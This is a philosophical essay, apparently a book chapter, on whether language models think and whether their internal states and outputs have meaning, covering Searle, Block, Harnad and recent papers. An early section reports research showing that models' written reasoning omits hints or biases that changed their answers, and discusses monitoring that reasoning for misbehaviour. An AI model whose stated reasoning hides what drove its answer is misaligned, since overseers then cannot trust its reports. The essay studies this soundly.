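His two reasons for doubt are that written reasoning can misdescribe what led to an answer and that it can leave things out. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A) on the next question, but their explanations gave other reasons for the choice and didn't mention the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions for models trained to reason at length, and looked at cases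 where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%.

Models can also work through intermediate steps without writing them down. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" directly, the J-lens showed 21 becoming prominent first, then 42 some layers later, and finally the answer, 49. A written explanation afterwards might list the same three numbers, but it would be new text, not a recording of those layers.

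Written reasoning can help a model reach an answer even when it is a poor report of the model's computation. Each token becomes input for later tokens, so the model can use the text as Otto uses his notebook. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by deleting the ten most active J-lens patterns at each token across a band of layers. Performance on mathematical word problems suffered much more when the model had to answer at once than when it could write out the steps. Their explanation is that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to carry in its activations.

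Written reasoning therefore supports the claim that thoughts can be processed as information, with text as one of the forms that carry it. The text is also discrete and easy to pass on. Whether it reveals the rest of the computation probably depends on the task. When a problem is too hard to solve without writing, the crucial steps are more likely to appear in the text, but a hint or a bias can affect the answer without appearing there.

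Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the easiest ways to notice that it is misbehaving, so people who supervise models care about monitorability. This is how well a reader or another program can detect from the reasoning what a model is doing. If monitorability fell from one model to the next, it could mean that more of the computation had moved into the activations, making the written reasoning a smaller part of whatever thinking the model does. It could also mean that the reasoning was as large a part as before but had become harder to interpret.

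## Whether a machine's symbols mean anything to the machine

Researchers have found a pattern in a language model's activations that they label "spider", and they can change the model's answers by replacing it. But the pattern may be about spiders only for the people who study the model. Decades ago, philosophers were already asking whether the symbols in much simpler programs meant anything to the programs themselves.

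### Meaning of one's own and meaning on loan

Suppose the navigation program's entry for the bridge is the number 4417 followed by a 0. Engineers agreed on a list of road numbers and chose 0 for "closed", so the entry means that the bridge by the mill is closed. Philosophers say the entry has derived intentionality, which means it is about something because people use or interpret it in a certain way. Ana's note has derived intentionality too. Her thought that the bridge is closed seems different, because nobody had to decide what that state of her brain would stand for. If it is different in this way, its intentionality is original.

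Dennett doubts that human and machine intentionality differ very deeply. He thinks natural selection shaped brains roughly as engineers design programs, so human intentionality is derived too. But natural selection has no thoughts, and therefore no meaning of its own to pass on. If Dennett is right, a process can produce meaning without an interpreter, and training a neural network might be such a process.

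Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, wrote that "in artifacts we extend our own intentionality". People speak figuratively when they say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think that this derived intentionality explains station signs and computer-written weather reports well, because their designers linked each phrase to a kind of data. No designer linked a chatbot's sentences to facts in this way, so any meaning its words or internal states have must come from somewhere else.

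### The Chinese room

Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives badly burned and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include that detail. Some researchers claimed that programs like this literally understood the stories.

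Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which shapes to hand back in response to which other shapes. Without his knowing it, one batch is a story, another contains questions about it, and the shapes he hands back are answers. He gets so good at this that people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. His argument can be set out like this:

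1. A program consists of formal operations, which identify symbols only by their shapes.
2. To understand a story, one has to know what its words mean.
3. Someone could carry out any such operations without knowing what the symbols mean, as Searle does in the room.

Running a program is therefore never enough by itself for understanding.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he saw brains as machines that think. He said that something made of different materials might think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. But he didn't explain which of the brain's powers matter, so his view gives no way to check whether another machine has them.

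According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and follow them in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He also found it absurd that the combination of a man who doesn't understand Chinese and "bits of paper" could understand it. According to a letter in The New York Review of Books, this remark showed that Searle had misunderstood the reply.

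Memorising the rules doesn't settle the matter. Suppose Searle memorised a chess program written as operations on numbers, while someone outside turned his numbers into moves. He could beat strong players without knowing that he was playing a game. A system inside him would still be playing chess, despite his ignorance. Searle could say that understanding, unlike playing chess, requires a conscious subject. But then his argument depends on a claim about consciousness, which facts about symbol manipulation alone don't support.

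The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with theories that words refer to things through causal links with them. Searle noted that people who make this reply concede his main point, since they require more than a program. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera and others move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing.

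Searle was right about the concession, but the ignorance of the man inside the robot is a poor test of whether the robot understands. A cell in Ana's brain doesn't know that its signals come from her eyes either. If causal links can give the robot's states content, they can do so even if the man doesn't know about them. Searle denied that causal links can do this, but his thought experiment shows only that the man lacks the content.

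### Whether everything computes

Searle's Chinese room argument was meant to show that symbols don't have meaning just because of their form. It assumes that we know which things are running programs, which Searle treats as a separate question in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that just about anything "can be described in computational terms". He also claimed that physical objects don't even have symbols in them until someone describes them that way. If so, saying that the brain computes would be trivial and couldn't explain thinking.

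Hilary Putnam gave a related argument in 1988. We can illustrate it with the six-step machine that produced the conclusion "Ana should take the ferry". As a stone warms in the morning sun, its temperature passes through a series of values. We could call the temperature at six o'clock "start", the next two readings "if-C", and so on up to "write-F". Under these labels, the stone goes through all the machine's states in the right order.

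David Chalmers replied that a machine's table also specifies what it would do in other circumstances. If the fifth cell had held a B, the machine would have stopped without writing anything. Nothing in the stone corresponds to having a B in the fifth cell, so we can't tell from our labels what the stone would have done. Chalmers also required separate physical parts to play the roles of separate parts of the computation. Piccinini adds that a computing mechanism has the function of following a rule, so it can malfunction, which a warming stone can't.

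*Searle's Argument*, an outline of Searle's reasoning, begins with the premise that if many different materials can run a program, anything can. This doesn't follow, because a key can be made of brass, steel or plastic, but not of a liquid.

These replies refute the claim that a stone runs every program, but a real computer can still be described in more than one way. Suppose an electronic gate produces a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if low voltage stands for "true". Its physical structure determines how it responds but not what its voltages stand for.

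### Where the content could come from

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a symbol-processing computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and proposed that a system must connect some of its symbols to things by recognising those things through its senses. It can then learn other symbols by description, so a system that can recognise horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

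A model trained only on text fails Harnad's test. Many current models are also trained on images, which gives them some of the contact he wanted, but that isn't enough to determine what a state represents. A state that responds to pictures of closed bridges also responds to patterns of pixels and to barriers, which is the difficulty Dretske had with natural information. Harnad's test may also be too strict for individual words, since people talk about plenty of things they couldn't recognise.

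*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives the example of Luke, who has read just one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they would say nothing about anyone. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

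The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history. So it is a mistake to argue that models receive only strings of symbols and therefore can't produce words that refer. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that a model's words do refer. That depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense, and belonging may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do.

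In another thought experiment, Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen. If he writes about Peano, he presumably refers to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But when Izzy writes "Get me out of here!", we assume he wants to get out, whereas a model that produced the same words might not want anything.

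Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the model's *words* refer and leave aside whether the model itself does. A photocopy of Ana's note is still about the bridge, but it means nothing to the photocopier. For the words to mean something to the model, its own states would need content.

Teleosemantics, a theory associated with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, derives a state's content from its function. The function depends on what earlier states of that kind did that explains why the system still has them. Training resembles natural selection here, because it shapes a model's weights according to how well they predict text. A model's states could still be about things other than tokens, just as a frog's visual states are about something like flies even though natural selection favours reproduction. A state's function depends on how it contributed to success. If a pattern improved predictions by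 tracking which bridge in a news report was closed, that tracking could be its function.

However, the pattern might have helped by tracking which words people often write near "bridge", and its training history may not determine which description is right. Later training that rewards correct answers makes a stronger case for content about the world, because success then depends on what is true. But if people give the rewards, an answer that only sounds right may earn the same reward. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that causal links combined with a history of selection can ground a model's states, even without a body or image input.

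On a different approach, a state's content depends on its role in reasoning. For instance, to mean "and" by a symbol is to be ready to infer "A and B" from A and B, and to infer either one from "A and B". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that language models can have meaning in this way because they learn the relations among words. A model that gives a different number of legs when researchers replace "spider" with "ant" seems to have a state that plays some of the right role.

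Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that the pattern for "and" also fits an electrical panel, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and that the pattern is the logical "and" only if what it connects already has content. This is a good objection to relying on role alone. The navigation program's search steps would work just as well on an imaginary map, so they don't make its symbols about real roads. But role could still contribute to content if something else tied some of the states to the world.

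### The argument that chatbots' outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own argument has two premises:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whatever produces it has the right intentions.
2. Language models can't plausibly have these intentions.

They conclude that what language models produce has no literal meaning.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example for the first premise, Sita sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that what she said is false, so her intention must help to determine what "bat" means, even when another interpretation is much more natural. They then extend the argument beyond ambiguous words. Any set of marks could belong to infinitely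 many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which language she is using.

These intentions needn't be conscious. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita implicitly intends to say that a bat is stuck in the window if she says so because she thinks it is. They think language models lack even implicit intentions. A model's tokens often don't match words, and "bat" gets the same numerical code whichever kind of bat the text is about. Engineers can train the same sort of network on proteins or brain scans, and its codes don't indicate which kind of data it is handling. A language model has learned to predict tokens, so that is the most it could intend to do. People still learn things from its output because they interpret it as if a competent speaker had produced it, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning".

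Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but they reject the first premise. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" instead. She loses the point because what she said was false, even though she didn't intend to say it. Or suppose a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for the doctor's child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm." The doctor wasn't telling the nurse to do anything, but it would be bizarre to say that the sentence had no meaning.

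On their view, which word someone produces depends on which item their mental store of words supplied and on the chain of uses linking that item to the word's origin. Convention then gives the word its meaning. This also explains Sita's case, because she selected the word for the animal. Her case therefore doesn't show that meaning requires an intention, and the slip of the tongue is good evidence that meaning doesn't require one.

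To apply this to a language model, Stone and Stojnić need the model to select words in a similar way. A model's activations for a word reflect the surrounding tokens as well as the code with which the word enters, and Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that these activations differ between senses of a word. For example, "racket" near "tennis" ends up with different numbers from "racket" near "din". Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about "bat" would be a problem if the model used only the initial code.

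Others reject the second premise. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a communicative intention would be in such a system. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account suggests an answer. If an implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and what a speaker says, then a model whose "ant" pattern leads it to answer "6" has at least part of an implicit intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could deny that the pattern represents ants, but facts about tokens and training don't show that it doesn't unless theories such as Millikan's are wrong.

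In 2024 Lederman and Mahowald proposed that a model's output might have derived meaning without any intentions, roughly as a photocopy does, because the process that produces it is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. In reply, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine the same training text written in a language whose words meant very different things. The model would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that it was never sensitive to intelligibility. The meanings do affect the weights only through the text. But a person's brain could also be the same in surroundings that gave her thoughts different contents, as Putnam's Twin Earth suggests, and we don't conclude from this that she means nothing.

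Lederman and Mahowald found a harder case for their own proposal. They asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure, and it described the life of "Marion Starlight", who was recognisably Robespierre. Because the name had no earlier history, they thought it could refer to him only if GPT-4 intended it to. Stone and Stojnić reply by imagining a friend who writes the same description while trying to describe another revolutionary, Paul Barras. They think the text would still be about Robespierre. People may disagree, since the friend could reasonably protest that Marion Starlight was Barras and that the description was wrong.

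The first premise looks false, at least as a claim about every meaningful sentence. So when a chatbot tells Ben that the bridge is closed, its sentence can be true or false in the ordinary way. Stone and Stojnić deliberately leave open whether the chatbot itself means anything by the sentence.

### If content requires experience

Some philosophers think that all original intentionality comes from conscious experience. Searle held that an unconscious state can have content of its own only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. Horgan and Tienson argued that there is something it is like to think a particular thought, and that this experience helps make it the thought it is. This is plausible because hearing a sentence in a language one knows feels different from hearing it as noise. The view would also help with a problem that many other theories cannot solve. Causes and functions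 may not determine whether Ana's state is about a closed bridge or a barrier across a road, but she seems to know which she is thinking about.

One objection is that experience may not be specific enough to determine what a thought is about. It is hard to say what in Ana's experience makes her thought a thought about a bridge rather than about something that only looks like one from the road. Her double in another town would presumably have the same experience while thinking about a different bridge, though defenders can reply that experience fixes only narrow content. Unconscious states are harder to accommodate. Ana still believes the bridge is closed during dreamless sleep, so defenders have to say that this belief gets its content from the conscious thoughts it could produce.

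If the view is true, a language model without experiences has no content of its own, however good its training or its connections to the world. Its sentences could still have their public meaning, and Ben could still use them to avoid the bridge. Its internal states could be about something for the model only if it was conscious, and researchers have no agreed test for that. Even a conscious model might produce sentences about bridges while its experiences had nothing to do with them.

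If the view is false, a machine could have internal states that are about bridges without being conscious. Grzankowski and colleagues allow for this when they defend ascribing beliefs and desires to language models under certain conditions but urge more caution about consciousness. The Chinese room argument would then be less persuasive, because even though Searle notices that he doesn't understand the symbols, the system he is part of could have states with content that nobody in the room experiences.

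## Whether a language model's processing is thinking

A language model could have internal states about bridges and ferries without using them to think. A thought experiment about a machine suggests that storing a lot of information and giving good answers may not be enough for thinking.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that would pass without any intelligence, by which he meant thought or reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people often present his example as a decisive objection to the test.

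Suppose the test lasts an hour. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation two people could type in that time where one person's replies all make sense. To make those replies convincing, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha might say. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster".

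Nobody could build this machine. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, strings of 100 words. Most are gibberish, but even without those there are far too many. Block considered an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. His argument didn't depend on anyone being able to build the machine, because he was attacking a definition on which being intelligent just *is* being able to reply sensibly to anything.

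Turing may not have meant his test as a definition of thinking. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes Copeland and Proudfoot's view that Turing claimed only that machines that do well in the test actually think. McDermott can't see what difference this makes, but it seems to make some, because if no lookup table could be big enough, any real machine that passes must do something other than look up its replies.

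Block thought that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, whoever built it. The intelligence his own machine shows is that of its programmers. If it makes a pun, one of them thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but his games don't show how well he understands chess.

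McDermott replies that the table need not contain anyone's witticisms. If scientists had a computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could turn it into a table of what the model would say in every case. He argues that anyone who credits the model with thoughts should credit the table with them too, since the table is just an optimised version of the model. Similarly, someone could run the navigation program on Ben's phone overnight for every pair of addresses in town and store the routes. The next day, the phone could look up the same directions for Ben, but it would be odd to say that it was searching for a route, because the search happened overnight. Any thinking that went into McDermott's table would likewise have happened before the judge asked anything. His example does show that the replies needn't be borrowed from people, which makes Block's comparison with a toaster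 less obviously fair.

A language model isn't a table of this kind. Even a trillion weights are far too few to store a separate reply to each of 10⁴⁰⁰ strings, so the model has to compute most of its replies. The "spider" and "ant" experiment is also evidence of intermediate steps. Block's example still suggests that we need to know how a system produces its answers, but it doesn't establish which ways of producing them count as thinking. Block says that it would be chauvinist to deny intelligence to Martians just because their minds work differently from ours, and he admits that he can't say much about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacks.

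### Rational and not rational

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue from what thinking requires. Their argument has two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.

Both claims can be true only if ChatGPT doesn't think. "Rational" here means that most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the premises entail or support the conclusion.

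In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain the reasoning for the second premise. Stoljar and Zhang hold that ChatGPT's premises could only be about patterns of words. Suppose its premise is that "cheese" often follows "the moon is made of". If it concludes that the moon *is* made of cheese, it has confused words with what they describe. If it instead concludes something about words, the inference might be correct, but it would only be thinking about words.

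The second premise therefore depends on whether a model's states can be about anything other than text. If training has given a model a state that tracks whether a bridge is closed, the model can reason from a premise about the bridge. Facts about words can also be evidence about the world. For example, if twenty local newspapers print "the bridge is closed", the bridge is probably closed.

For the first premise, Stoljar and Zhang ask us to imagine a creature that never once draws a conclusion its evidence supports. They think it would be better to say that this creature isn't a thinker than that it is an extremely bad one. Gottlieb and colleagues disagree, and argue as follows:

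1. Anything that is being irrational is making incorrect inferences.
2. Incorrect inferences are inferences.
3. Making inferences is a form of thinking.

So anything that is being irrational is thinking. The second step needs defending, because a phrase like "decoy duck" doesn't refer to a kind of duck. But a mathematics teacher who marks an inference wrong still accepts that the pupil made one.

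Gottlieb and colleagues find support for the second step in three very different theories. Paul Boghossian holds that people who infer something take their premises to support it. They can be wrong about this and still be inferring, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent is still seeing the stick. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that an inference follows a rule built into the mind. The rule could be a bad one, like that of the machine that concluded the bridge was closed because Ana should take the ferry. Cameron Buckner treats inference as judging that one case is like others. His example is a group of lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness who misjudges the depth of the sand has still made an inference.

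These cases show that a thinker can make a bad inference, but Stoljar and Zhang described a creature that makes no good ones. A chess player can make an illegal move by mistake, but someone who makes only illegal moves isn't playing chess. Dennett and Davidson, who think we can ascribe beliefs only to largely rational creatures, would probably say the same about thinking. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory, however, a mind with only bad rules could make nothing but bad inferences. Whether the first premise is true therefore depends on what inference is, and philosophers disagree about that.

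### Does a model only associate?

Gottlieb and colleagues don't think language models are irrational. They suggest that if models think at all, they probably do so only by association. For example, someone who hears the word "unscrupulous" may think of lawyers. This is a kind of thinking, but the person hasn't concluded anything, so the step is neither rational nor irrational.

They tell association from inference by looking at what can change the step from one thought to another. If Ana has inferred from a barrier that the bridge is closed, telling her that workmen forgot the barrier can change her mind. But someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel sick at the smell of it even after learning that poison in the fish caused the vomiting. Associations can change through extinction, as when a dog hears a bell many times without getting food, and through counterconditioning,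 as when a shock collar makes leaving the yard unpleasant. If only these methods, and not reasons, can change a step directly, the step is probably associative.

Gottlieb and colleagues apply this test to the main ways of changing what a language model does. They count further training on text as extinction. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". If its developers then train it on Wikipedia, where that combination is rare, the link weakens. They count training on people's ratings as counterconditioning, since a model that gets low scores for replying "that's a stupid question" stops saying it. They set aside changes to the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, because such changes aren't aimed at any particular step.

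Conversation with a model is the hardest case for their view. If a user writes that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can answer that 4 goes with 9, as if it had worked out the rule 2*x* + 1. They grant that this doesn't look much like association. But they argue that a reason can guide a thinker only if the thinker believes it, that a model's beliefs would be in its weights, and that a conversation doesn't change the weights. They conclude that nothing a user says can guide the model as a reason.

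This assumes that only a lasting belief can guide reasoning. But a man with amnesia who can't form new memories can still respond to a reason. If Ben tells him that the bridge is closed and asks how to cross the river, he may say "by ferry", then forget the conversation ten minutes later. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, and a model's activations, or the text in its context, might serve the same role.

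The way a step was trained also does not determine what kind of step it is. If a teacher rewards a child for correct answers until she masters long division, the child has still learned a procedure.

Models that reason at length before answering make both problems more pressing. Suppose Ben asks one how to get to work by nine when the bridge is closed. The ferry leaves at 8:40 and takes 15 minutes, and his office is a ten-minute walk from the landing. The model might first suggest the ferry, then work out that he would arrive at 9:05 and recommend driving to the other bridge. If Ben adds that the walk takes only three minutes, the model might switch back to the ferry, which would get him there at 8:58. Ben's one sentence would have changed the model's conclusion without repeated pairing or reward. By the standard that separates Ana from the person who can't stand lutefisk, this change looks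 like a response to a reason.

Gottlieb and colleagues could answer that Ben's message gives the model a new starting point and leaves the old step unchanged. If he deleted the message, the model would recommend the other bridge again, but Ana would do the same if she forgot what he had told her.

Other evidence is mixed. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research suggesting that networks of this type don't handle variables as formal rules require and are only partly systematic, but Feng's probes suggest that some models keep track of which person goes with which country. The drift of Turpin's models towards answer (A) looks like association with an added argument.

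The evidence that models associate is stronger than the evidence that they do nothing else. People associate too. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people who study a list containing "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often remember seeing "sleep", though it wasn't there. Models sometimes make a similar error, presenting as fact something that merely fits the subject. Neither error shows that the person or model only associates.

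### The case for attributing mental states

Grzankowski and colleagues think that treating a chatbot as having a mind is a reasonable starting point. They quote Stevan Harnad's example of a lifelong pen-pal. You wouldn't need to see the pen-pal to conclude that they had a mind, and it would be arbitrary to drop that conclusion only because they turned out to be a machine. You could still drop it for a better reason, such as discovering that every letter came from Block's lookup table.

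A more theoretical case starts from a model's internal states. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued in 2024 that language models plausibly have mental representations under several theories, including those based on information and on function. Goldstein and Levinstein reached no firm conclusion on whether these representations amount to beliefs and desires. Most theories of belief also require stable dispositions to act, and a chatbot that gives different advice when a user rephrases a question may lack them.

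Grzankowski and colleagues examine two ways of debunking claims about a model's mind. One, which they call the robustness strategy, is to point to the model's failures. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor will suspect that the student memorised the answers. Critics similarly argue that models don't understand what people believe, because small changes to a puzzle about someone's beliefs can make the models get it wrong.

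Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure is evidence that an ability is missing only if its absence best explains the failure. People often judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone, which is impossible, but psychologists don't conclude that people can't reason about probability. This reply is less convincing if each failure needs a different excuse, just as a tutor would be right to stop believing a student who offered a new one for each failed test.

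The other strategy, which they call etiological, offers a different explanation of how the model came to behave as it does. It works well against Block's machine, which prints sentences from stored conversations, because that fully explains its replies without beliefs. It works less well when the explanation is only that developers trained the model to predict text, since this explains why the model has its processes but not what they are. Similarly, natural selection shaped human brains through survival and reproduction, but people can still reason about other subjects, such as bridges.

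### Thinking as a sense

The German philosopher Markus Gabriel rejects the comparison between people and programs. In *The Meaning of Thought*, first published in German in 2018, he argues that thinking is a biological sense, like sight or hearing, that puts living beings in touch with reality. He denies that it is a form of data processing. On his view, a program is at best a model of thinking, and even an accurate and useful model would not itself think.

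Gabriel's view fits the fact that Ana's thinking is connected to what she sees, feels and needs, while the navigation program needs nothing. But thinking may not be like a river in this respect. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, but a simulation of someone adding 347 and 702 does find the sum. If working out how to cross the river is more like addition than like a storm, a machine could do it without being alive.

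The word "thinking" might refer only to a biological process, as "water" refers only to H₂O. Or it might be more like "flying", which people first applied to birds and insects and later, correctly, to aeroplanes. Block's Martians are consistent with Gabriel's view, because they are alive. But anyone who agrees that thinkers can work very differently from us needs a reason to deny that they could also be lifeless. Our having met only living thinkers is a weak reason, because until recently there were no lifeless candidates.

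### Ryle's criteria and a problem about a ferry

Gilbert Ryle would have been suspicious of looking for one process that all thinking shares. In *The Concept of Mind* he asked what we look for when we call a person's action intelligent. A well-regulated clock keeps good time, and a circus seal can perform its tricks perfectly, but we don't call either intelligent for it. Ryle contrasted habits, which people acquire by drill and simply repeat, with skills, which they adapt as they go. A skilled person is ready to notice and correct mistakes, and is still learning. Ryle's later remark that thinking is "hunting" adds the criterion of trying to find something out.

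Ryle was writing about people and died long before anyone built a language model, so applying his criteria to one is an extrapolation. He might not have accepted the results.

Ben could test whether the model that advised him about the ferry had a skill or only a habit by changing the times, adding a second ferry, or saying that he has a bicycle. If the model handles all of these changes, it has something more adaptable than the seal's trick. It is harder to say whether the model is still learning. Its later steps depend on its earlier ones, and it can use Ben's corrections for the rest of the conversation, but it may make the same mistake again in a new conversation with the same weights and no saved notes.

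The model also seemed to correct itself when it worked out that Ben would be late. However, people often write things like "wait, that's too late" when they solve problems, and a model could have learned the phrase without learning to check its work. Researchers could test this by inserting mistakes into some of its calculations but not others. If it stops to reconsider just as often when nothing is wrong, the phrase is only a mannerism. If it usually catches the mistakes and leaves the correct steps alone, it is doing at least part of what Ryle meant by being ready to correct lapses.

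Trying to find out is the most difficult criterion. The model drops a plan that fails, tries another, and stops when it has one that works. But Ben is the one who needs to get to work, and the model may have no goal beyond producing the kind of answer that scored well in training. It could still be trying, since a schoolchild who cares only about marks can try to solve a problem. Some people will say that nothing can try unless success matters to it, and Ryle's remarks don't settle whether they are right.

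Block's machine is a problem for this approach, because for an hour it would seem to have every skill Ryle mentions. As Block reads him, Ryle held that a disposition is just a matter of what someone would do, so the machine ought to count as thinking. Someone who follows Tanney in denying that Ryle was a behaviourist could answer that the machine isn't correcting anything. When it prints "wait, that's too late", the thick description is that it is repeating a line someone else wrote. This answer seems better to me than calling the machine a thinker, but it depends on where the line came from as well as on behaviour.

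Ryle's distinction between thin and thick descriptions also casts doubt on two common arguments about machines. The first is that a language model thinks because it processes information, but a spreadsheet processes information too. The second is that a model can't think because it *only* processes information. The same reasoning would imply that Rodin's Thinker is only murmuring, not thinking. Gottlieb and colleagues, citing Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, call this kind of mistake the redescription fallacy. A model does multiply numbers and predict tokens, but it doesn't follow that it does nothing else.

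### Who would be thinking?

If thinking occurs when a model helps Ben, we should be able to say what is doing it. The trained model is one candidate, but it isn't solving anything while its weights sit unused on a disk, and when in use it may be handling thousands of conversations at once. Suppose one user has told it that the bridge is closed and another that it has reopened. If the model were a single thinker, it would be accepting both claims at the same time.

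Another candidate for the thinker is a running instance, the computation that handles one conversation. It has a beginning and an end, and what it does at one moment affects what it does next. Gottlieb and colleagues usually speak of the underlying model and hope that the difference doesn't matter. But it matters to their argument about frozen weights, because the conversation changes the instance's activations and the text it works from, even though it doesn't change the model's weights. So if the instance is the thinker, it could take in a new reason from Ben.

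A third candidate is the character that seems to be speaking, such as a friendly assistant or a pirate that Ben has asked the model to play. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats people's dealings with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. Sherlock Holmes thinks in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, but Doyle had to do the real thinking. If the pirate is fictional in the same way, its thoughts about the ferry are fictional too, but something still has to work out that Ben would arrive at 9:05.

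Many systems also contain more than a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, a program that writes prompts for the model, runs other software for it and keeps track of the task. If the harness saves a note about the ferry and gives it back to the model the next day, the whole system can learn from Ben's correction even though the weights stay the same. It is then more plausible that the system remembers than that any single instance does, just as Otto, and not his notebook, remembers the way to the museum.

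Inference in part of a system isn't always inference by the whole. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that early visual processing draws inferences about what is in front of us, but we don't make those inferences ourselves. So an inference inside the network wouldn't necessarily be made by the instance, the character or the larger system.

The running instance seems the best candidate for what solves Ben's problem, because solving it takes time and each step depends on the ones before. But Ben could copy the conversation just after the model worked out that he would be late, then tell one copy that he has a bicycle and the other that he has hurt his foot. He would get two different plans, and each copy would have an equal claim to have done the first half of the thinking, which happened only once.
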